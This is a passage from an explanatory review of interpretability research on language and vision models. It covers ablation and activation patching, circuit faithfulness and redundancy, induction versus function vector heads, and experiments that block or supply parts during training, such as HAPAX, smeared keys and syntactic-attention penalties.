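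4. See how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have changed, and repeat for other components.

Suppose the behaviour of interest is the answer "Rome". In noising, the researcher copies activity from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. If the model stops answering "Rome", the component was necessary for that answer. In denoising, the researcher copies activity from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. If the model now answers "Rome", the component's activity was sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can disagree, depending on how the parts combine:

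| How two parts combine | Noising one part | Denoising one part |
|---|---|---|
| The output needs both | Breaks the behaviour | Does not restore it |
| The output needs either one | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

Patching can find only the parts that handle the difference between the prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching between them cannot find the parts that recognise the language or the type of question.

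Denoising also doesn't show that a component can produce the answer on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but only because its saved activity already reflects the information the head copied. A stricter test keeps the component running and replaces the activity of everything else.

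In the finished network, ablation and noising can test whether a component is necessary, while denoising and isolation test forms of sufficiency. These methods don't test the two developmental claims because they don't change the training run.

### Standards for a proposed circuit

Researchers usually propose a group of components, rather than one, to explain a behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, picks the right name when a sentence mentions two people. For example, if a sentence first mentions that Mary and John went shopping and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The model scored the right name above the other in 99.3 per cent of such cases. The proposed circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others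 turn attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

They judged the circuit by three standards:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains every component that the model uses for the task.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no component that is irrelevant to the task.

To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the other heads' activity with averages from sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it is. The circuit did better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the most demanding tests. It also does not explain the whole computation, because they left the MLPs running.

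The circuit's induction heads helped to detect the repeated name rather than to predict the next token by copying, so a head's usual label doesn't reliably indicate what it does on a particular task. Two other heads lowered the score of the correct name, and removing their contribution improved the model's performance on the task.

Barez and colleagues turn necessity and sufficiency into scores:

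necessity = 1 − (performance with the component ablated / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything else ablated / normal performance

They recommend comparing both scores with those of random groups of the same size. They also recommend measuring the effect on other tasks, since a component is not specific to the behaviour if removing it harms performance on everything.

### Redundancy and backup heads

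Consider a model in which either of two heads, A and B, can do most of the work on a task:

| Heads active | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A and B | 90% |
| A only | 88% |
| B only | 88% |
| Neither | 20% |

Removing head A lowers performance by 2 percentage points, for a necessity score of 0.02, and removing head B has the same effect. Removing both lowers it by 70 points, for a score of 0.78, so the pair is necessary even though neither head is necessary by itself. Each head is also nearly sufficient given the rest of the network, because restoring one to a model that lacks both recovers 68 of the 70 points. Testing the heads one at a time and adding up the losses would account for only 4 of those 70 points.

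The example also shows how a circuit can be faithful without being complete. A circuit that includes head A but not head B still reaches 88 per cent, so it looks faithful. But removing A from both the circuit and the full model would reduce the circuit to 20 per cent and leave the model at 88, so the circuit is incomplete. If the circuit includes both heads, removing either one makes almost no difference, and a crude test of minimality would count each as unnecessary. A better test is to remove some of the other heads first, then check whether removing the head in question makes a difference.

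In GPT-2 small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues found "backup name mover" heads, which do not normally copy the name to the output but begin to do so when the researchers ablate the regular name movers. Measuring only the intact network would miss this ability. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by Tom McGrath and colleagues in which this kind of compensation replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. If a head normally adds 10 to the score of the right answer, ablating it would then lower the score by only about 3. GPT-2 small could also still do the task well after losing any single MLP except the one in the first layer, but not after losing all of them.

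Redundancy can also change during training. At step 32,000 of Pythia-1B's training, zeroing all eight first-layer heads together reduced the correct bracket's lead by 2.80, while the reductions from zeroing each head separately added up to only 0.078. At the end of training (step 143,000), the joint reduction was 1.56 and the separate reductions added up to 1.33. The intact model's lead was almost the same at both checkpoints, so measuring it alone would not have revealed that the heads had become less redundant.

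### Induction heads and few-shot learning

The early ablation evidence for induction heads relied on the in-context learning score, the difference between the loss at token 500 and the loss at token 50. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning by this measure. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted both from ordinary word patterns and from the context. When an ablation damages the model's ability to use word patterns, the context can contribute more, so the score can improve while the model gets worse. They also found that the effect of removing several heads together was not the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

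Ablation studies also need a control, because removing any heads may do some damage. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, compares removing the most induction-like 2 per cent of heads in each layer with removing as many random heads.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, whose activity represents the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. They studied 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find FV heads, they shuffled the answers in prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then used a form of denoising, replacing one head's activity with its average on unshuffled prompts and measuring how much more likely this made the right answer. They identified induction heads by their attention patterns on repeated random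 tokens.

In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent for both induction and the FV measure. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But the two properties were related. In most models, FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly on the FV measure.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of the attention heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. But when they spared the strongest function vector (FV) heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters had about the same effect as removing random ones. Removing FV heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.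 In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

They also tested whether the FV heads' output was sufficient for a task by adding its average for that task to the model's internal state on prompts with shuffled answers. This restored most of the normal accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

The choice of measure explains much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 more than removing FV heads did, though the two effects were closer in larger models. Induction heads can therefore help a model predict long texts without being the main reason it can learn a task from ten examples.

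The comparison somewhat favours FV heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads for their attention patterns. They reduced this bias by evaluating the ablations on other tasks. Their result concerns induction heads that are not strong FV heads, so it doesn't show how much induction contributes in heads that do both.

In checkpoints from seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise, and FV heads appeared around step 16,000. Many FV heads had earlier been strong induction heads, but no FV head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help models develop the FV mechanism. Alternatively, FV heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as their attention patterns become more varied. The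 first explanation doesn't account for the FV heads that never had high induction scores. The second is hard to reconcile with the ablations, because removing FV heads that showed little induction still did serious damage.

### One circuit across 154 checkpoints

Ji and colleagues repeated ablations throughout training and compared their effects with the geometry of the loss. They asked whether the components whose removal has the largest effect are also those whose parameters the loss constrains most tightly, and whether the two measures change at the same time. If so, researchers could use geometry to find mechanisms without already knowing how they work.

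The task was to close nested brackets of up to four types. Pythia-1B chose the right closing bracket at 59.5 per cent of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal continuations. When only the four closing brackets were compared, it ranked the right one first 86 per cent of the time.

The researchers identified the circuit by intervention, without using geometry. They ablated each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) and then restored components to an ablated model until it had recovered 80 per cent of its normal lead. After further tests, they assigned 26 components roles in five stages: encoding each bracket, updating a record of the open ones, identifying which type must close next, converting this into a closing bracket and adjusting the final prediction. Removing the directions that carry the record of open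 brackets reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 58 to 63 per cent. This is good evidence that the model uses the record, although the circuit does not explain everything the model does on the task.

For the geometry, they moved one component's parameters slightly and measured how far the model's predictions shifted:

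shift in predictions ≈ ½ Σ μ_i u_i²

Here u_i is the movement in direction i and μ_i is the curvature in that direction. The shift is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The Fisher trace is the sum of the curvatures, here multiplied by one half. To measure a component's causal effect, the researchers zeroed its output and calculated the same divergence.

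They then compared changes in the Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the causal effect. After controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the median rank correlation across the components was 0.51, and it was positive for 97 per cent of them. This sounds like a way to see individual mechanisms form, but most of the agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared. Each component's Fisher trace followed the typical causal effect in the model almost as closely as it followed the component's own:

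| Change in | Correlation with change in the component's own effect | Correlation with change in the model's median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of tightly constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to rescaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The number of constrained directions is closer to what the LLC is meant to measure and more specific to each component. However, its correlation with the component's own effect was only 0.09 for the 26 circuit components, compared with 0.47 for the others. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component can become more influential along directions that the loss already constrains, which does not increase the count. Sensitivity to rescaling matched the effect of a full ablation by far the best, but this is less surprising because slightly reducing a component's output is already a small ablation.

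A component's Fisher trace can also change because other parts of the model change. In a sample of 33 components, about 21 per cent of the change came from the component's own weights, 35 per cent from the weights that supplied its input, and 44 per cent from those that mainly processed its output. A change in a component's geometry is therefore weak evidence that training has changed that component.

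The match between LLC estimates and ablation effects also depended on the text. At the final checkpoint, component rankings by the two measures had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit. With the parameter movements scaled differently, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. These results come from one model and one task, and they support using geometry to suggest which components to test, but not replacing the tests with it.

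### Samplers that move the parameters too far

Ji and colleagues avoided the usual sampler for their main measurements because it moved the parameters too far. They judged the distance by defining a region around each checkpoint in which the model's predictions, loss and accuracy hardly changed. With the standard settings, the sampler moved weights by about three to seven times their typical size, and none of its 48 runs ended inside the region.

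With the settings from an earlier sweep of the whole training run, the final model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to an average of 10.56 during sampling. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so the sampled models had lost nearly all ability to do the task. With the standard settings and a small step size, the sampler instead partly trained the model on the bracket strings, so the loss fell below its starting value and most LLC estimates were negative.

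Pulling the samples more strongly towards the checkpoint did not solve the problem. To keep them inside the region, the pull had to be about 7,000 times the standard strength, and the samples then depended almost entirely on the pull and the random noise rather than on the gradient of the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore drew parameter settings directly from a narrow distribution around the checkpoint and checked that they stayed inside the region.

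This weakens the usual interpretation of earlier LLC estimates for large models, such as those of Urdshals and colleagues for the Pythia family. A smooth curve of estimates may describe how the model responds to severe damage rather than how tightly the loss constrains it near the checkpoint. Earlier samplers may not all have moved too far, because the distance depends on the model, the settings and the data. Separate tests of behaviour and attention heads also support the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in small transformers.

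An estimate from a sampler that moves too far may still contain information. In Pythia-1B, such estimates followed the gradual formation of an internal record of the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after controls. But changes in the estimates and the record from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.02, so the estimates did not help to date the record's formation.

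### Whether a network divides into parts at all

Circuit analysis assumes that a network contains parts that researchers can usefully separate. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, made one version of this assumption testable. They divided a trained classifier into smaller networks, one for each class, by learning which of the original units to keep without changing the weights. They then combined the smaller networks' answers and set three conditions:

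- On the 20 per cent of inputs where the original was least decisive, the combined answers could differ from the original's in at most 10 per cent of cases.
- For any two of the smaller networks, the units they shared could make up at most half of all the units that either used.
- Each smaller network had to omit at least 30 per cent of the units that the researchers could remove.

The first condition covers close decisions because two networks with similar overall accuracy can still disagree on them. The other two rule out the trivial solution of using nearly the whole network for every class. One pruning method, for example, changed only 1 per cent of the close decisions, but the smaller networks it produced overlapped by 99 per cent.

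A small BERT language model that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes met all three conditions, with 5.2 per cent disagreement and a maximum overlap of 36 per cent. The same kind of model failed when sorting news articles into four classes, with 21 per cent disagreement. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models mostly divide in this way and vision models do not, but one success in two language tasks is weak evidence of a general difference. A suitable division may also exist where their method found none under the chosen limits.

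A network that does not divide by class can still have understandable parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that individual neurons are already meaningful units in most modern networks. In a retrained image model with an improved architecture, Cammarata found at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. A neuron that detects wheels could be easy to understand and still contribute to several classes, so both findings could be correct. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. Even if a neuron has a clear label, that alone does not show that the network depends on it.

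### Why one checkpoint is not enough

Even a perfect ablation study of a finished model would show only what that model depends on now. Ji and colleagues ablated three heads in layer 7 of Pythia-1B at several checkpoints, using strings with two types of bracket. The table shows how much the correct bracket's lead fell when they removed each head. A negative number means the lead grew.

| Head removed | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
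|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:4 | 0.280 | −0.139 | 0.111 | −0.242 | −0.053 |
| 7:5 | −0.014 | 0.244 | 0.137 | −0.080 | −0.027 |
| 7:2 | −0.014 | 0.205 | 0.279 | 0.123 | 0.219 |

At the last checkpoint, only head 7:2 helps, and an ablation study there would not show that the model had once relied on 7:4. At step 1,000, the same study would have identified 7:4 as important, but not 7:2. Repeating the ablations at every checkpoint shows when the model depended on each head, but not whether 7:2 could have taken on its later role if 7:4 had never contributed.

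Removing heads from a finished model also leaves open whether induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector (FV) heads. In large finished models, removing induction heads that are not strong FV heads does little harm to few-shot learning. This would be expected if the model needed induction to develop FV heads and later stopped relying on it, but also if FV heads would have formed without it. Telling these possibilities apart would require preventing induction heads from forming during training and checking whether FV heads still appeared.

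## Blocking or supplying a part during training

Researchers have tested the two developmental claims by blocking parts of a network during training, supplying them, or making them easier to learn. These experiments are harder to interpret than ablations of a finished model, because the network keeps learning after the change and may learn a substitute.

### Induction in a single layer

An induction head normally depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement with a "smeared key", which mixes each position's key with the one before it:

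new key at position j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In the sequence "B C ... B", if s is 0.5, half of the key at C comes from the first B, so a head at the second B can find C without relying on another layer. If s is 1, the head works as usual, so the model could learn not to use the change.

Olsson and colleagues found that ordinary one-layer models gain little from a long context, judging by the in-context learning score. With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the ability to use a long context, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. This supports the claim that induction is sufficient for in-context learning to develop, at least by this measure. It also weakens the suggestion that induction heads and in-context learning appear together only because the model has learned to pass information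 between heads in different layers, since a one-layer model has only one attention layer.

However, smeared keys let every head search for pairs of tokens, which could help with kinds of prediction other than induction. They also made less difference in larger models. Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, so other mechanisms may also contribute.

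### Supplying the circuit piece by piece

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated which step of an induction circuit delays the others. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no MLPs. Every sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the right one in the context. For a while it picked at random between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

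They first retrained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one of the eight second-layer heads active throughout. Every run learned the task, though later than the full network. No particular head was therefore necessary for learning the task, and the extra heads mainly made learning faster. Ablating heads in the full network after training gave similar results. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping only that head left accuracy at 98 per cent.

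Singh and colleagues then used a method they call clamping. From the first step of training, they set part of the network's activity to what a perfect circuit would produce, and let gradient descent train the rest. The reasoning is similar to that for the deep linear network described earlier, whose response is a product of weights. Suppose an output depends on a · b · c, the correct value of each is 1, and all three start at 0.01. The gradient for a is proportional to b · c, which is 0.0001, so learning starts with a long plateau. If b and c are already 1, the error in a shrinks smoothly from the start. A plateau that remains after clamping suggests that at least two interacting parts still have to form.

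| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar to the unaided network |
| The complete first-layer step | Matching and copying | Drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | The first-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
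| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth decline |
| Attention to the correct label | Copying | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the sudden change comes from three parts that each develop smoothly: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. Earlier accounts had often treated copying as easy. The division also explained how the data affected timing. Training on more characters slowed matching but not copying, and training on more labels did the reverse.

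In these runs, supplying a step was sufficient only to make the remaining steps form faster; the network still had to learn them. Supplying just the previous-token attention pattern hardly helped, and forcing that pattern on all the first-layer heads severely slowed learning, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying.

The method of supplying a part also matters. When Singh and colleagues gave a new network the finished first-layer weights of another run, the network learned much faster if both runs had started from the same random weights. All the supplied layers worked, but the new network's second layer had to learn where to find the information in each one's output. Clamping activity instead of weights reduced this problem.

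Progress measures can also be misleading here. Singh and colleagues tracked the copying step by correcting the attention pattern at each checkpoint of an ordinary run and measuring the loss. By this measure, copying appeared to emerge suddenly. But when they supplied the correct attention from the start of training, the network learned to copy smoothly. The sudden change in the ordinary run apparently occurred because copying could not develop until the other steps had.

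### Suppressing attention to grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, blocked a structure in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. During ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. It normally appears shortly before the model improves on a grammar test. To find out whether the improvement depends on it, they added a term to the loss:

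total loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the highest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model has to prefer sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" to versions that end in "himself", so guessing would score 50 per cent. The other score is an average over language tasks for which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

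| Training | Prediction loss | Fine-tuned tasks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Syntactic attention promoted | 2.39 | 59% | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% |

When syntactic attention was suppressed, the usual sharp rise in grammar scores did not occur, but the final score was still 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the ordinary model. This supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. They accept that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the grammar. Promoting syntactic attention did not raise the grammar score and made the model worse at predicting words, so the experiment doesn't show that more of it is sufficient for better grammar.

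Comparing finished models would have suggested a different conclusion, because the strength of syntactic attention did not correlate significantly with the grammar score across 25 ordinary BERT runs. Perhaps a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention. In the runs that promoted it, grammar began to improve before the attention reached full strength.

The suppressed models' loss began to drop early, around step 6,000, before syntactic attention would normally have formed. They became better then at using long stretches of text to guess a hidden word, and only later at using short ones. Their attention also depended less on how close two words were. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models relied on the general content of a passage rather than on local grammar, although attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a model uses.

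When the researchers lifted the penalty at step 3,000, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, and the prediction loss was slightly lower at 100,000 steps. The advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When they lifted the penalty much later, syntactic attention never rose as sharply as it usually does. Lifting it during the early drop produced the worst models. Because lifting the penalty later leaves a model less time to recover, Chen and colleagues also measured each model exactly 50,000 steps after lifting it, and found the same overall pattern.

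Whether grammar itself mattered is less certain. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty probably also discouraged attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues accept that they may have suppressed a structure closely associated with syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself. Penalizing attention between grammatically unrelated words at the same distances would help separate the effect of grammar from that of distance.

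### In-context learning without copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the claim that induction heads are necessary for in-context learning. It introduces HAPAX, a training method that ignores the loss on any token a model could predict by copying. For example, if "B C" appears twice in a text, the loss on the second C is ignored. Unlike data filtering, HAPAX leaves the repeated text in the data, so the model can still read it. Where the loss does count, copying what followed an earlier B always gives the wrong answer, so HAPAX both stops rewarding copying and discourages it.

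Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model this way, with the same design as Pythia-1B, and compared it with an ordinary model trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX ignored 31.7 per cent of those tokens. To test whether having fewer tokens to learn from could explain a failure to copy, they trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random. At step 5,000, where that control run ended, the ordinary model correctly continued 93.7 per cent of repeated random sequences, the control 93.5 per cent and the HAPAX model 13.3 per cent, so the choice of tokens caused the difference.

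The block reduced copying but did not eliminate it. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's copying accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. One of its 128 attention heads had at some point scored above 80 per cent on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Of the ten heads with the highest scores, six made the token they attended to less likely, so they worked against copying despite looking like induction heads.

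The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce rather than find in the question. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Each prompt contained five examples. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one could appear among the examples, so the researchers also used prompts whose examples left it out.

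| Tasks | Prompts | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 | Answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | Standard | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Translating words (8) | Standard | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level classification (3) | Standard | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Sentence-level classification (3) | Answer excluded from the examples | 4.7% | 18.1% |

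The second row probably overstates HAPAX's ability. If a task has only the labels "positive" and "negative", excluding the right answer from the examples means that all five show the wrong one, so a model that avoids repetition has an advantage even if it hasn't understood the task. The standard prompts have the opposite bias, because a model that copies labels will often be right by luck. The tasks on word forms, word meanings and translation are a fairer test. Their answers rarely repeat, so the choice of prompt hardly affected the scores, and the HAPAX model did better on both groups.

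Şahin and colleagues found a similar result in models with 2.8 billion parameters. The model trained with HAPAX scored 25.2 per cent on standard prompts, and the one trained normally scored 23.0 per cent. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored tokens that resembled a copy, lowered the one-billion-parameter model's score to 10.9 per cent. That version ignored more than half of the training tokens, so the drop may come from losing other useful training signal.

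Some tasks still depended on copying. Accuracy at picking the first of three listed words fell from 94.9 per cent with ordinary training to 19.1 per cent with HAPAX. Removing induction heads after training had a matching effect on sequences of artificial tokens. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted such sequences at chance level once all their induction heads were removed.

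The experiment also changes how to interpret the smeared-key result, which relied on the loss at tokens 50 and 500. In two further HAPAX runs, predictions at token 500 became worse than at token 50, yet the ability to answer from examples appeared at about the same time as in ordinary runs. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared and the two kinds of training gave similar results. The earlier improvement with smeared keys may therefore have been mostly in copying.

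Function vector (FV) heads still formed under HAPAX, and ablating them reduced performance on these tasks more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. FV heads evidently do not need the usual burst of induction heads to form. This is evidence against the idea that induction heads are a stepping stone to FV heads, but it doesn't refute it, because the few weak induction heads that remained may have been enough.

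A looser kind of induction may also have survived. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a whole word instead of individual tokens, and which models use for tasks such as translation. Şahin and colleagues found these heads at similar strength in both models. Olsson and colleagues had included matching by similarity in their broad hypothesis about induction, so HAPAX is evidence against the narrower claim that models must suddenly form token-copying heads before they can learn such tasks from examples.

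The evidence is limited because the main comparison used one random seed, and the two further pairs of runs used different hardware and numerical precision. The control with randomly chosen tokens covered only the first quarter of training. Both models also scored poorly on many tasks, so more demanding forms of in-context learning might still depend on copying.

### Early damage that lasts

The experiments so far blocked or supplied a particular structure, but one can also disturb a whole period of training to see whether the network recovers. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained image classifiers on blurred pictures, then switched to sharp ones at a chosen epoch. They took the idea from animals whose vision never becomes normal if something obstructs it early in life. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs,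 the final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp pictures. A temporary blur did the most harm around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none if it came much later.

A critical period appeared even in a network with a fixed learning rate. The failure to recover therefore cannot be explained entirely by the common practice of lowering the learning rate as training proceeds, which makes later updates smaller. A lack of good data does not fully explain it either, because replacing the pictures with random noise, which contains no information about the objects, did less lasting damage than blurring them. This suggests that the network learned something from the blurred pictures that interfered with its later learning.

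*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) controls for recovery time. Its networks had two pathways, one for the left part of each picture and one for the right. One pathway received blurred input at first. After removing the blur, the researchers trained every network for 180 more epochs, however long the blur had lasted. Longer blurring still led to lower final accuracy, and the effect was larger in deeper networks.

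These results show that a normal early period of training can be necessary for a normal outcome, but they do not identify a component that has to form then. Ranadive and colleagues' network slowly recovered after they stopped suppressing class selectivity, but the blur experiments show that early damage can persist even after long training without blur.

Whether the effect counts as damage may depend on the test. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) argues that lasting blur can reduce accuracy, but that early blur followed by sharper pictures may be necessary for representations that are robust to disturbance. The proposed reason is that low-detail pictures force a learner to combine information from larger areas. BERT's small, temporary gain from 3,000 steps without syntactic attention fits the same general idea that delaying an easy strategy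 can help a network learn something else first.

### When the outcome becomes stable

Critical periods show when a network is sensitive to bad data. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), asked when it stops being sensitive to ordinary randomness. They copied a partly trained network and continued training both copies on the same data, but in different random orders and with different random alterations to the pictures. To compare the two results, they mixed their parameters:

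W(a) = (1 − a) · W₁ + a · W₂

As *a* goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the first network to the second. The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two networks. If both networks make errors on 8 per cent of pictures and the worst mixture on 40 per cent, the barrier is 32 percentage points. A large barrier means the two runs reached solutions that cannot be mixed without a large increase in error. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, and Frankle and colleagues call the network stable from the point where the copies separated.

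Researchers can find when this stability begins by forking a run at many steps. Standard image classifiers became stable early in training. Most of the improvement in accuracy may come after that point, but the random order of the data no longer determines which connected region of solutions the network ends in.

This does not mean that all later behaviour is settled. Two networks can have the same average error and no barrier between them, yet answer particular questions differently. The test also covers only the ordinary randomness of one training procedure, so new data or a new objective could still move the network to a different solution. Nor does the test identify which part of the network made the outcome stable.

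### Small subnetworks from early in training

The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns sufficiency. It proposes that a large network contains a much smaller one that can reach the same accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights. Researchers look for these "winning tickets" by repeating three steps:

1. Train the network and remove the connections with the smallest weights.
2. Reset the remaining weights to their values at the start or at an early checkpoint.
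3. Train the smaller network again.

If each round removes a fifth of the remaining connections, about 11 per cent are left after ten rounds. Resetting the remaining weights to an early checkpoint instead of their starting values is called rewinding. Frankle and colleagues found that the choice of reset point can matter. *Model Merging* (2026), a review of ways to combine trained networks, explains that this is because the smallest subnetworks reach full accuracy only when training is already stable to random noise. Training large image classifiers is not yet stable at the starting weights, so researchers have to rewind to a slightly later point. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) treats both these early trainable subnetworks and critical periods as signs that much is decided in the first part of training.

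If a subnetwork succeeds after rewinding, its connections and early weights, together with further training, are sufficient for the final accuracy. But the researcher selects those connections by training the full network to the end, so the selection depends on information from later training as well as the early checkpoint. Testing random subnetworks of the same size would show how much the selection contributes, and training the same connections from fresh random weights would show how much the early weights contribute. The result would still concern only overall accuracy, and the connections sufficient for it may not correspond to a mechanism anyone can describe.

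Random starting weights may favour certain attention heads for the role of induction head, though other heads can also learn it. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with a single active head in each run, the head that learned fastest was also the first to become a strong induction head in the full network. Şahin and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern in a language model. They inserted the output of layer 4 from step 5,000, which included information about previous tokens, into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among those with the highest scores at the end of ordinary training.

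### Substitutes and side effects

Blocking a part during training changes what the network learns afterwards, so the blocked model differs from the ordinary model in more than the missing part. In the ordinary one-billion-parameter model, ablating the two strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy almost to zero. The same kind of ablation did less damage in the HAPAX model, which had spread the computation more widely. If the blocked model does badly at a task, the cause may be the missing part or any of these later changes.

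The network may also rebuild what the researcher has removed. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to block induction heads by penalising their attention pattern. The prefix-matching score fell, but the model still copied, because it learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting any head that began to look like an induction head, but a model with 160 million parameters then formed about three times as many of them as usual. When they reset the optimiser's record of recent updates for those heads too, training stalled. A researcher who checked only the attention pattern could have concluded that in-context learning survives without induction, when the model was still doing induction another way. Researchers therefore need to test whether the model can still perform the blocked function, as Şahin and colleagues did with repeated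 random sequences.

Researchers can also control for side effects. In a second run, they can make a change of the same size aimed at something else, as in the model that ignored randomly chosen tokens. They can apply the same penalty at different times, as Ranadive and colleagues did, which can show whether the penalty itself does the harm. Giving every network the same amount of training after the block ends rules out lack of recovery time as the cause.

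Forking runs from one checkpoint could control the comparison better, because the runs would share the same history. A researcher could copy the checkpoint four times, block a part in two of the copies, and train all four further. The difference between the two unblocked copies would show how much variation to expect from chance. Repeating this from later checkpoints would show when the network no longer needs the part to develop the behaviour.

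Even with good controls, an ability may disappear because of a side effect that nobody controlled for. If the ability survives and the blocked function is really gone, the part was not necessary for the ability to develop under those conditions. But the network may have developed the ability in a way that it otherwise would not have. For example, a model trained with HAPAX can learn to answer from examples with very little copying, but an ordinary model could still rely on induction heads while it learns to do so.

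## Changing the training data to change what forms

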